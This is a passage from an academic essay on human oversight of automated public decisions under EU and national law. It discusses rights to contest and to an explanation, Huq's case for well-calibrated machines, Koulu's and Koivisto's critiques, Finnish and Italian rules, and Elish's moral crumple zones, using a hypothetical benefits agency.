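Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly serves fairness in these senses. They criticise how it divides oversight between providers and deployers, and its lack of provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last. The Act does least for empathy, because the abilities listed in Article 14 all concern the overseer's relationship with the system, and the overseer never has to speak to the person affected. A caseworker at the benefits agency could have all these abilities and still never learn about the night in hospital.

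### A right to contest

Contestation means challenging a decision and having it reconsidered. It requires more active human agency than oversight does, because the affected person acts on their own reasons instead of relying on somebody else to notice a mistake. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should adopt an individual right to contest AI decisions. Their model is due process, the constitutional principle that government must follow fair procedures before it deprives people of life, liberty or property. American proposals at the time concentrated on regulating whole systems, for example through audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban wanted this right in addition to such measures, and would extend it to decisions by private companies.

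They classify rights to contest by whether lawmakers write a precise rule or an open standard, and by whether the law regulates mainly the procedure or also gives people substantive rights, which help determine who should win. The examples below apply this scheme to the benefits agency.

| | Mainly procedure | Substantive rights as well |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | A claimant has 30 days to object, and the agency must reply within 14. | The same deadlines apply, and the agency must pay unless it produces documentary proof of fraud. |
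| Open standard | A claimant may object, and the agency must consider the objection fairly. | The agency must reverse any refusal that is unreasonable in the circumstances. |

Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to an open standard about procedure. It entitles people to contest certain automated decisions, but sets no deadline and no criteria for when a challenge should succeed. Kaminski and Urban noted that regulators had given no meaningful guidance on what the right involves. An open standard can adapt to unforeseen cases, but an agency may read every objection, reject it with a standard letter and believe that it has complied.

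A right to contest is also of little use if nobody can reconstruct the decision. Researchers such as Marco Almada have therefore asked how to build contestability into systems from the start. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues use the term "contestable AI by design" for systems that remain open to human intervention throughout their life. For the benefits software, this would mean storing the data behind each recommendation, recording their source and giving claimants a way to correct them. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* also recommends planning for challenges at the design stage, and points out that one person's challenge can uncover a fault that affects many others. If the population register sent the agency 300 old addresses, the first successful objection should lead the agency to check the other 299.

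### The right to an explanation

People can seldom challenge a decision effectively if they do not know the reasons for it. The main European ruling on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

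CK asked how the company had assessed her. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and invoked trade secrecy for the rest. The information it gave her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had to give her a better explanation, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered the company's answer sufficient. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the CJEU what a company has to disclose.

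The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people subject to such decisions "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The judges derived it from the purpose of the right, which in these cases is mainly to enable people to express their point of view and contest the decision.

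According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The benefits agency could write, for example, "The system would have recommended payment if your address had matched the population register." The claimant would then know which document to send, which they could not tell from a letter that mentioned "inconsistencies in your profile".

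Companies can no longer withhold an explanation simply by invoking trade secrecy. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. Review by an authority or court also helps when an explanation might be false, which was a real possibility in CK's case because her score was contradictory. She could not have checked the company's account herself, since an expert in the case thought that this would require data on how the company had scored other people.

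Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers most of the listed high-risk uses, including decisions on public benefits, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Legislators did not postpone Article 86 itself, but they did postpone the definition of a high-risk system, on which it relies. It is therefore doubtful whether claimants can use the right before December 2027.

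The two rights leave a gap. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation even when a caseworker made the final decision with care, but it gives no right to have the decision reconsidered, and the GDPR's right to contest does not cover such a decision. The claimant can learn what the software contributed but needs ordinary administrative law to challenge the decision. That may be enough against a public agency, but someone refused a loan by a private lender may have no way to act on the explanation.

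### The case for a better machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq disputes the premise that people need a human to get what they deserve. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because a conscientious official looked into it. Huq thinks the case shows that people need a better system, even though a human caught the mistake.

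His first reason is accuracy. Machines often make fewer mistakes than people at the tasks governments use them for, and people who review their results may add errors. Huq's example is American sentencing, where the Supreme Court in 2005 made the federal guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

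Huq also doubts that human decisions are more dignified. A claimant who has to describe their poverty to a hurried stranger, who may dislike them, might prefer a machine that does not judge them. The people who design a system also build reasons into it when they choose its data and goals. And if the law makes eligibility depend on a fixed list of facts, a claimant's further reasons are irrelevant whether a person or a machine decides.

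He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Roughly, the system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the usual standards of performance, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. Courts could enforce this right, but the remedy would usually be to repair the system, which helps everyone affected by its errors, including people who would never have complained.

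Huq worries that the wrong people complain. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge low grades that their children deserved. If fallible reviewers accept some of these challenges, appeals increase the number of errors. The same could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose it refuses 200 claims, 150 rightly and 50 wrongly, and a fifth of the claimants in each group appeal. Reviewers grant 80% of the justified appeals and, by mistake, 30% of the unjustified ones. They correct eight errors and add nine, so the total rises from 50 to 51.

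But the result depends on who appeals, which a good explanation can change. Suppose that clear letters help claimants see whether their refusal was a mistake, so that 60% of those wrongly refused appeal but only 10% of the others do. The same reviewers now correct 24 errors and add 4.5 on average, which reduces the total number of errors to 30.5. The figures are invented, but the example suggests that the right to an explanation answers part of Huq's objection.

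A deeper problem with Huq's proposal is that good overall performance does not settle what an agency owes to each person. Suppose 100 claims each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, and the software estimates this exactly. If the agency refuses all 100, it refuses about ten honest people, and better calibration would not help them. Huq replies that the law tolerates some mistakes, since courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty. But the comparison undermines his reply, because criminal defendants get a trial before they can be convicted and can appeal afterwards, while the ten honest claimants would have had neither.

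Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject the comparison between human and machine accuracy for another reason. They argue that automated systems rely too heavily on what can be expressed in numbers, and that this changes the nature of the decision. A caseworker has to decide whether a claimant lied, but the software measures how closely the claim resembles past frauds. It can do this better than a person and still not establish whether the claimant lied. Solove and Matsumi add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be.

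Huq agrees up to a point, since he would not use machines for decisions with an ethical element. That exception is broad, because benefits law is full of questions that are partly ethical, such as whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment. But it would be unwise to defend human control by pointing to what machines cannot do. Huq was writing in 2020 about systems that predict outcomes from data, whereas current language models can discuss at length whether an excuse is reasonable. The argument that claimants deserve a human will have to rest on who should exercise moral judgement over them rather than on who is able to.

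### No right against a bad human decision

A related objection is that the GDPR protects people from decisions made solely by machines but gives them no corresponding right to escape a bad human decision-maker. Suppose a caseworker who uses no software refuses half of all valid claims from people with foreign names, and a tested system would refuse only 2% of them. The claimants cannot demand that the system decide instead. This would be very odd if the rules were meant to secure accurate and equal treatment.

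Special rules for automated decisions are justified partly because other laws already apply to human caseworkers. Claimants can appeal, demand reasons and sue for discrimination, and these rights are much older than the regulation of algorithms. Special rules also make sense where one faulty system can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices. The argument from existing law is good for public agencies but weaker for private companies. For example, a lender may owe an applicant less of an explanation when an employee rejects a loan on a hunch than when software rejects it.

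The objection suggests that people have a claim to a hearing or an explanation whether a human or a machine makes the decision, and that the seriousness of the decision is a better reason for these rights than the use of a machine.

### The wrong person in the loop

The remaining premise is that the human overseer required by law can give people what they deserve. But Green and later researchers found that people often fail to correct algorithms even when they have the authority to do so. Koulu adds that an agency can easily prove from its logs that somebody was in the loop, but not that their involvement was meaningful, and warns that oversight could become an "empty procedural shell".

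One reply is that poor oversight results from breaking the rules, not from a fault in them, since an agency that assigns exhausted people to oversight violates Article 26 of the AI Act. This defence is fair where the agency could have done better. It fails if well-trained and well-supported people also miss most errors, as several experiments suggest they often do.

A better reply is that most of the overseers in those experiments saw the same information as the machine, or less, and had to work out unaided whether it was wrong. A caseworker who hears from the claimant has more help. They can find the old address by reading the tenancy agreement the claimant sends, without first having to suspect a record that looks normal. Evidence that people are poor at monitoring machines therefore does not show that they are equally poor at considering appeals, though automation bias could still make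 them too reluctant to believe the claimant.

This reply supports the right to contest much more than it supports Article 14 of the AI Act. The overseer under Article 14 watches the system and need never meet a claimant, whereas the person who intervenes under Article 22 of the GDPR does so at the claimant's request and has to consider the claimant's point of view. Apart from an accurate result, most of what people deserve from a decision-maker can come only from the person who intervenes.

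### What survives if overseers correct few errors

If the pessimists are right that overseers catch only a small share of a system's mistakes, some protections would lose most of their value and others would lose almost none of it.

| What the agency owes the claimant | If overseers miss most errors |
|---|---|
| A correct and non-discriminatory result | Oversight adds little, and the agency has to rely on testing, audits and better software. |
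| Judgement of the individual case | This survives only where caseworkers form a view of their own. |
| A hearing | This survives if the person who listens can change the result. |
| A way to contest the decision | This survives if reviewers give new evidence its proper weight. |
| An explanation | This does not depend on overseers, but on records and disclosure. |
| Rules that people can follow | These do not depend on overseers either, but on the grounds that the agency uses. |

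The argument is fairly strong for the EU Charter rights to good administration and to an effective remedy, because people exercise them by asking questions and making objections. It works for dignity to the extent that dignity depends on being heard by someone who can act. It is weakest for the right to equal treatment, because discrimination, unlike an outdated address in a file, may be invisible to both the claimant and the overseer. A woman with a foreign name may receive an accurate explanation of why her claim was refused, find nothing wrong with it and never learn that the software treats people like her more harshly.

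An individual right to contest does not solve that problem, since the claimant would need to see other people's cases. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes that lawmakers recognise group rights to contest AI systems, as well as individual rights. A claimants' association with access to 1,000 decisions could compare refusal rates and challenge the software itself. The association would then exercise control on behalf of the people the system affects, which neither the caseworker's stop button nor the claimant's own appeal provides.

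## The argument that human control preserves existing institutions

A duty of human oversight gives an institution a new task without changing who runs it. At the benefits agency, the director still sets the criteria, the caseworkers answer to the director, and a claimant who objects has to persuade the agency or a court. Some legal scholars therefore suspect that rules on human control preserve existing institutions and their authority more than they protect claimants.

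### Effect, legitimation and intention

This suspicion usually combines three claims that need different evidence. The claim about effect is that the rules preserve or increase existing power. Testing it would require comparing who sets the criteria, who can stop a system and how often challenges succeed, either before and after a rule applies or between places with and without one. If the agency responds to an oversight duty by hiring three reviewers but still refuses as many valid claims as before, its power is intact, whatever lawmakers hoped. The comparison matters because the agency might have refused even more without the duty.

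Under the legitimation claim, the rules lead people to accept automated decisions they would otherwise reject. Researchers could look for evidence in experiments that tell only some people that an official checked a decision, or in records of agencies defending their software by pointing to its reviewers. People have good reason to accept the results if caseworkers correct most of the software's mistakes, so the complaint applies only where people trust a safeguard that doesn't work.

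The claim that lawmakers intended to protect institutions needs evidence from drafts, minutes, lobbying letters or testimony, such as a record of ministers rejecting a stronger right of appeal because it would burden agencies. The wording of a law is rarely enough, because a legislator who trusted caseworkers and one who wanted to shield the agency from criticism could have voted for the same wording.

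Any of these claims can be true without the others. A parliament might want to help claimants but pass a duty that mainly reassures the public. Or it might want to shield the agency but fail because judges interpret the duty strictly.

### Working back from the solution

Koulu's article tracing the human in the loop to air-traffic control also analysed three EU documents: the European Commission's AI strategy of 2018, its expert group's ethics guidelines of 2019, and the communication in which the Commission supported those guidelines. By then, decades of research had shown that people supervise machines poorly. Koulu suggested that EU policy might have favoured human control anyway either because policymakers overestimated how well people oversee machines or because human control served some purpose other than actual oversight.

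To find out, Koulu used a method from the policy researcher Carol Bacchi called "What's the Problem Represented to Be?". It assumes that a proposed solution implies a view of the problem. For example, a government that responds to unemployment with training courses implies that people are out of work because they lack skills rather than because there are too few jobs. The analyst works back from the solution to the implied problem, then looks for the assumptions behind it and for what the text leaves out. The analyst then asks the same questions about their own analysis.

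Proposing human oversight as the solution implies that the problem is a machine that acts by itself. Koulu found this framing even in the grammar of the documents, which made technology the subject of active verbs, with AI systems that "display intelligent behavior", take actions and threaten autonomy. The documents seldom presented developers, or the organisations that choose to automate, as sources of risk. Humans appeared mainly as abstractions, either the human in control or the human whose autonomy is in danger. The documents also described AI as a new force to which society must react quickly, and did not connect it with the office computers that had been changing public administration since the 1960s.

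The grammatical subject of a sentence describing a failure affects which remedies look natural. If the sentence is "the AI wrongly refused 50 claims", the obvious remedy is to have somebody watch the AI, but if it is "the director bought untested software and dismissed the staff who could have checked it", the obvious remedy is to restrain the director.

Koulu found that mistrust was another implied problem. The experts warned that if people could not trust AI systems, they might be slow to adopt them and society would miss the benefits. Oversight was therefore meant to make people more willing to use AI as well as to protect them. This openly stated aim is the best evidence in the documents for the claim about legitimation.

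The documents also left out whole fields of law. In the strategy, the Commission considered product liability, data protection, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but not competition law, tax law, or administrative and procedural law, although Koulu argues that the omitted fields already provide effective legal protection. Competition law would raise the question of whether one vendor supplies every benefits agency in the country, and administrative law that of whether the agency may delegate refusals to software at all.

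Koulu somewhat overstates the absence of people. The experts' guidelines contain a short passage that gives developers and deployers separate tasks, and their definition of a human in command includes the power to decide not to use a system. The Commission may also have left out national taxes and administrative procedure because the EU has limited power over them. That does not explain why it left out competition law, where the EU's powers are among its strongest.

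Koulu concludes that the documents use human control to justify more automation. The analysis makes this plausible as a claim about how the texts work, but it provides no evidence about policymakers' intentions and little about the documents' effects. Koulu's method examines the policy itself instead of the people who made it, and Koulu quotes Bacchi's caution that governments need not set out to present a problem in a particular way. Koulu also did not test whether reading the documents made anyone more willing to accept automated decisions.

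### An easy safeguard to adopt

In a second article from 2020, Koulu asks why human oversight appeals so much to lawmakers. One reason is that it resembles what institutions already do. Officials have always made the decisions, so a rule that keeps an official involved requires no new idea of what a decision is. To implement it, programmers can add an approval button and legislators can add a right. In the earlier article, Koulu described the alternative as gruelling debates about technological change and existing imbalances of power.

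A safeguard this easy to adopt can also become the "empty procedural shell" that Koulu warned of. Officials would follow the procedure and the agency would cite it to justify automation, but it would not protect anyone's fundamental rights. It could even make matters worse by letting the agency present a loss of discretion as human control, when caseworkers who once decided claims now approve recommendations instead.

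Koulu finds a precedent in Kenneth Laudon's 1974 study of computers in American public administration. Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s hoped that computers would make government more rational without a political fight over its goals or any redistribution of power. Laudon also found that projects tended to focus on saving money, central control and monitoring employees when a central authority outside the organisation set their objectives, and on improving the organisation's work when it set its own. The study is old and did not concern oversight rules, but its evidence about the effects of computer projects suggests that the same duty of oversight could work differently in an agency that chose its software to help caseworkers than in one that had to accept it from the finance ministry.

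The law sometimes explicitly links automation to human review. Schwemer and Koivisto's article on Verfassungsblog discusses the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires qualified staff to be involved in deciding a user's complaint about a removed post. This requirement implies that the platform may automate everything before that stage. Similarly, under Article 22 of the GDPR, a national law may authorise the benefits agency to refuse claims automatically, and one condition is that claimants can obtain human intervention afterwards.

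This can be a fair exchange if reviewers promptly restore payments to most people whom the software wrongly refused, because claimants then get quick decisions and lose little. But if hardly anyone knows about the review, the agency gains permission to automate and claimants gain almost nothing. Whether oversight is an empty shell therefore depends on facts that Koulu's articles do not measure. Green's review of the evidence on overseers' performance gives firmer support for a similar conclusion, that policies relying on people to correct algorithms create a false sense of security and legitimise the use of faulty systems. Human review can still reduce errors, however. In Michigan, fraud findings were wrong much less often when a human had reviewed them.

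### Officials as non-machines

Universiteit Leiden's *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026) summarises a lecture by Ida Koivisto, a professor of public law in Helsinki, who has also published the argument as an article. Koivisto believes that European technology law has created "new humans". Public law traditionally gives power to judges, civil servants and other office-holders because of their appointment, training and status. Rules on human intervention and oversight instead give tasks to "humans", whose main qualification is that they are not machines.

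Part of Koivisto's objection is that the word "human" blurs a difference in power. It covers both the person who has rights against the state and the overseer, who often works for the state. A phrase such as "human-centric AI" groups the two together in opposition to the machine. At a benefits agency, this makes the caseworker and the claimant look like allies against the software, although the caseworker works for the body that may refuse the claimant money. Talk of human control can therefore preserve an institution's authority by drawing attention away from it.

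Koivisto also criticises "naïve human exceptionalism", the lecture's term for the unexamined belief that people apply the law better than machines. This belief leads people to rank human decisions above automated ones with a human in the loop, and both above full automation, regardless of how good the decisions are. Even judges may not deserve this trust. Simon (2026), in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?*, argues that the main strand of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning, and attributes this to the mental processes that people need to make complex decisions at all. Schwemer and Koivisto warn that lawmakers may entrench flawed practices simply because people carry them out, and ignore improvements that good automation could bring.

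Koivisto proposes treating software, human legal work and even habits of mind as "legal technologies". The benefits agency might then have to test its caseworkers as carefully as its software. That would be useful, since few agencies know how often either makes mistakes.

The idea of the new human fits some rules better than others. The AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff, so being human is not enough under either. Treating officials as a technology also obscures their ability to resist orders, which can matter to claimants. If the director orders staff to ignore proof of a new address, a caseworker can object, refuse or testify about the order in court. Whether software would block such an order depends on what its vendor and the director allow.

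### Stability behind the language of rights

Mei and Sag (2025) make a broader version of the argument, about all European regulation of AI, in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*. They dispute the view that the EU puts rights first, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford defended in *Digital Empires* (2023). Bradford describes three competing models: an American one that favours markets and innovation, a Chinese one that favours state control, and a European one built on fundamental rights and a fair marketplace. Mei and Sag call the rights in the European model "rhetorical cover" for rules that manage risks and keep institutions stable.

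They argue partly from history that Europeans have tried since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 to stop any one state from dominating the rest, and that EU law continues this effort through measures such as limits on government deficits. They also compare European and American law on privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, employment and misinformation. On misinformation, the usual roles are reversed. A constitutional right to free speech prevents American governments from regulating much harmful content, while the EU has adopted systematic measures against it, so more regulation does not necessarily mean more attention to rights.

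Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) finds support for the same thesis in the structure of the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems identify risks, apply controls and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as manufacturers do under product safety law. The vendor of the benefits software could thus comply while expecting the agency to wrongly refuse some people, whereas a bill of rights does not normally let a company decide how many violations are acceptable.

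But Mei and Sag draw too sharp a contrast between managing risks and protecting rights. Legislators can require a company to reduce a risk because it threatens somebody's rights, and Article 14 of the AI Act includes fundamental rights among the things oversight should protect. The historical argument is also too general, because a centuries-old preference for stability could explain almost any rule the EU might adopt. It does not explain why legislators chose human oversight instead of compulsory audits or a ban.

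They suggest more specifically that the EU wants to prevent one state from monopolising the advantages of AI. The AI Act is a strange way to do this, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where such a monopoly would be most dangerous. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, so legislators may still have had this aim, but the exemption means they could not achieve much of it through this law.

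Bradford's account better fits some provisions, such as the ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban protects dignity and autonomy but does little for the stability of institutions. Evidence that legislators cared about the market does not refute the account, because Bradford also counts a fair marketplace among the EU's foundations and because laws usually pass with votes from people who have different aims.

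A right can protect someone even if legislators created it for another reason. CK, the Austrian phone customer, could demand an explanation of her credit assessment without proving that EU legislators had meant to protect her autonomy. Mei and Sag's thesis matters more for countries deciding whether to copy EU law. They rightly insist that a law's references to rights are no evidence that it protects them. The spread of EU law is not good evidence either because, as they point out, Bradford's own earlier work explains that companies adopt EU rules worldwide mainly because they need access to the European market. Mei and Sag do not claim that the American approach is better.

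### Which silences the AI Act filled

Both of Koulu's articles appeared before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Koulu warned that documents like the three EU texts tend to shape later law, so the Act is a good test of the analysis. If the Act repeated the texts' omissions, that would strengthen the suspicion that oversight shields institutions.

| Missing in 2018–19, according to Koulu | What the AI Act added | What is still missing |
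|---|---|---|
| Developers | Duties for providers on risk, data and design, with fines | An outside assessor for most listed high-risk systems |
| Organisations that use AI | Duties for deployers, including assessments of the effect on rights by public bodies | Certainty that a public body can be fined |
| The expertise an overseer needs | Competence, training, authority and support | A measure of effective oversight |
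| People subject to decisions | Complaints to a regulator and a right to an explanation | A right to have the decision reconsidered |
| Competition law | A duty on regulators to pass relevant findings to competition authorities | Limits on a vendor's market power |
| Administrative and tax law | Very little | Any rule on when an agency may automate |

The Act filled the gap on developers most fully. It also names agencies as deployers and gives them work to do. As Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs notes, only a narrow class of deployers must assess the impact on fundamental rights before using a system, but the benefits agency belongs to that class because it is a public body. It will also have to register its use of the software in an EU database. These duties count against the claim about intention, since legislators who merely wanted to shield agencies would hardly have made them register and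 assess their systems. (The agency does write its own assessment, however.)

People subject to decisions gained less. *User Accounts* (Koivisto, Koulu and Larsson, 2024) argues that the Act inserts a new figure, the "user-deployer", into the relationship between public authorities and private parties, and mostly leaves citizens out. The paper adds that because the Act applies to public and private bodies alike, its concepts remain disconnected from the established vocabulary of public law. A benefits agency and a supermarket can both be deployers, although only the agency exercises state power over people who cannot take their claim elsewhere.

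This criticism is a little too strong for the Act as adopted, since people can complain to a regulator and, in many cases, demand an explanation. But a regulator that upholds a complaint does not have to restore anyone's benefit. Koulu's description of missing developers and agencies is now out of date, but the concern about power still applies. The Act regulates how an agency may use software to assess benefit claims and leaves the question of whether the agency should use it at all to national politics.

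### Finland: automation up to the limit of discretion

Some laws go beyond requiring human oversight and reserve certain decisions for a particular office. These laws are a better test of the argument than policy documents, because one can ask who benefits from reserving each decision.

Between 2016 and 2019, Finland's deputy parliamentary ombudsman and Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee raised problems with the automated decisions that authorities were already making. The government proposed a general law in September 2022, and the committee gave its opinion the following January (Hirvonen, 2023). Parliament approved the law on 23 February 2023, according to *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Finnish pension insurer Varma. Since 1 May 2023, authorities have been allowed to automate a decision only if it does not require individual consideration. The law covers automation based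 on fixed rules, and the transport and communications agency Traficom says it does not use learning AI for automated decisions.

Under this law, the benefits agency could let software refuse a claimant who is 17 when the benefit starts at 18. It could not let software refuse someone for missing an appointment if an official had to judge whether the excuse was good enough. It also could not let software refuse someone because of a fraud score learned from past claims.

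Claimants with unusual circumstances get an official who can consider them, and those with simple cases get a quick answer. The Finnish Immigration Service's *Automated decision* lists some first residence permits for students and extended permits for researchers among the decisions its system can make. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* says that the authority tells people when it has decided their case automatically, and that they can apply for a review of a negative decision. The authority must also adopt and publish reasons for using automation in that type of case. Officials also benefit because they keep the work that calls for judgement.

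The authorities gain as well. Finnish Customs describes the law as the legal basis that allows automated decisions despite the GDPR's prohibition, and the agency had until 31 October 2024 to bring its existing systems into line. The rule that reserves discretion for officials thus also openly gives legal legitimacy to automated decisions on everything else. Parliament added the rules to the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act, whose stated purposes are to promote good administration and legal security as well as effective services (Finlex 2003).

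The reservation is weaker than it looks, because the authority decides in advance which types of case need individual consideration. Within the law, the Immigration Service also writes the rules its system follows. The people who write the rules can therefore end up with the discretion, and officials may not notice when a particular applicant is unusual.

An authority can also avoid the law's safeguards by keeping an official at the end of the process. PRH, the patent and registration office, explains that a decision does not count as automated decision-making under the Act when an officer verifies and finalises the system's draft. This boundary gives a less careful authority a reason to employ someone just to approve drafts, though PRH's officers may check every draft carefully. Customs does not automate sanctions, but it has begun to automate decisions on some requests for administrative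 review, the stage at which people challenge earlier decisions.

The Finnish law preserves officials' discretion and expands what authorities may lawfully automate, but it also gives claimants rights they can use. It supports the claims about effect and legitimation but does not show that it left claimants worse off. To show that, researchers would need to compare error rates and successful reviews before and after 2023.

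### Italy: judges and professionals

Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 reserves more decisions and work for humans. When courts use AI, magistrates (judges and prosecutors) must make every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. Practitioners in the intellectual professions, such as law and accountancy, may use AI only for supporting tasks, and human intellectual work must predominate. They must also tell clients in clear, simple language which AI systems they use.

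The rule on courts preserves the authority of judges, and it applies even if a machine would decide more accurately. But it also benefits litigants. In Italy the Ministry of Justice, which is part of the government, organises court services and regulates the use of AI in them. If software could decide cases, the government might influence judgments by choosing the software, including in disputes to which the state was a party. Reserving judgment for independent judges makes this harder. Losing parties can also read the judge's reasons and appeal.

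The best reply to the argument that human control preserves existing institutions is that people need some institutions, such as courts and fair procedures, to enforce their rights against other institutions. OQ and CK, who challenged their credit assessments, both needed a court that could overrule a public authority.

Koulu, whose analysis provides much of the support for the argument, shares some of this respect for institutions. In the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, Koulu suggests that Finland's centuries-old constitutional tradition may protect people and help challenge the idea that everything must be digital. The objection is therefore stronger against particular powers than against preserving institutions in general. For example, an agency's power to refuse claims without effective challenge deserves less protection than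 a court's power to overturn those refusals.

Italy's rule on the professions is harder to defend in this way. Its duty of disclosure helps clients, who can ask questions or go elsewhere. But the rule also requires human work to predominate, which mainly helps practitioners, because it protects the labour they charge for and depends on how much of it they do, not how well they do it. This requirement would apply even if AI drafted most of a contract better and more cheaply than a lawyer, and makes no exception for a client who would prefer this.

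Supporters can reply that professionals owe duties of care and confidentiality, and that those who do most of the work themselves are more likely to understand it. These are reasons to require professionals to check the result, which may take less time than producing it. The rule also binds only professionals, so someone who cannot afford a lawyer may still ask a chatbot to draft a contract. That person gets neither the human work the law is meant to preserve nor a lawyer's review of the draft.

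## Who answers for a failure, the overseer or the institution

If a caseworker at the benefits agency approved a mistaken refusal, people will naturally complain that the caseworker should have noticed. Giving someone a duty of control therefore tends to determine in advance whom people will blame. But the duty only assigns the overseer a task. Whether overseers deserve blame for failing at it depends on what they knew and could do, and liability law determines whether anyone owes the claimant compensation.

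### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Some organisations may intend this, but it can also happen by accident.

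One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and let more water drain away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room indicated this. The operators had to infer the water level from a separate tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

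Newspapers blamed the accident on "human error", meaning the operators' error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But managers had known about the blockages for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. The control room's designers had also left the operators to rely on a misleading reading.

The other case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the computer stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One pilot raised the nose, although the remedy for a stall is to lower it. Another pushed it down, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall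 warning stopped, only to start again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that the way regulators certify autopilots made the pilots likely to get the blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and the aircraft still crashes, only the pilot can be at fault under this standard.

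The AI Act could produce the same pattern. The vendor complies with Article 14 by making oversight possible, and the agency complies with Article 26(2) by assigning a suitable person to do it. If both can document this and a claimant still loses a benefit by mistake, only the caseworker is left to blame.

Elish's case about Three Mile Island is stronger than the one about the pilots. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information, but Elish concedes that the pilots had enough to react. The pilots mainly lacked practice, because the two junior ones had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Elish also studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

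An appeal court has since reached a different conclusion about flight 447. A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in 2023, but on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). It held that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines properly, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for such a failure. The court did not rule out pilot errors, but the presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000. The ruling is not final. Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation in *AF447 Flight* (2026), and DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reported that Air France would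 appeal too.

Blame can therefore move from the operator to the institution, but in this case that took 17 years. The victims' families pursued the case throughout, and a pilots' union joined the proceedings to argue against blaming only the crew (SNPL, *Crash du vol AF447*). A claimant who has lost a few months' benefits is unlikely to have such support.

Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish expects crumple zones to form just after a sudden, highly publicised event, but these accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Benefit errors also usually come to light slowly, which may make caseworkers less likely to be blamed. Australia's royal commission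 on the Robodebt scheme, for example, criticised ministers and senior officials most severely.

A single dramatic error is more likely to be blamed on the person nearest to it. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers were at fault for relying on such a match, but the chief and the companies had given them the system.

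### When it is fair to blame the overseer

People can fairly be blamed for failing to prevent a harm only if they knew or should have known about the danger and had the ability, authority and time to act. Suppose software recommends refusing a claim because of an old address, and a caseworker approves the refusal. Whether it is fair to blame the caseworker depends on these conditions.

| Condition | The caseworker's position | Who could have changed it |
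|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nobody has mentioned that the software misjudges people who have moved. | The vendor, which knows |
| Ability | The file contains only the old address, and the caseworker has no means of contacting the claimant. | The agency, which designed the procedure |
| Authority | Rejecting a recommendation requires a manager's signature. | The director |
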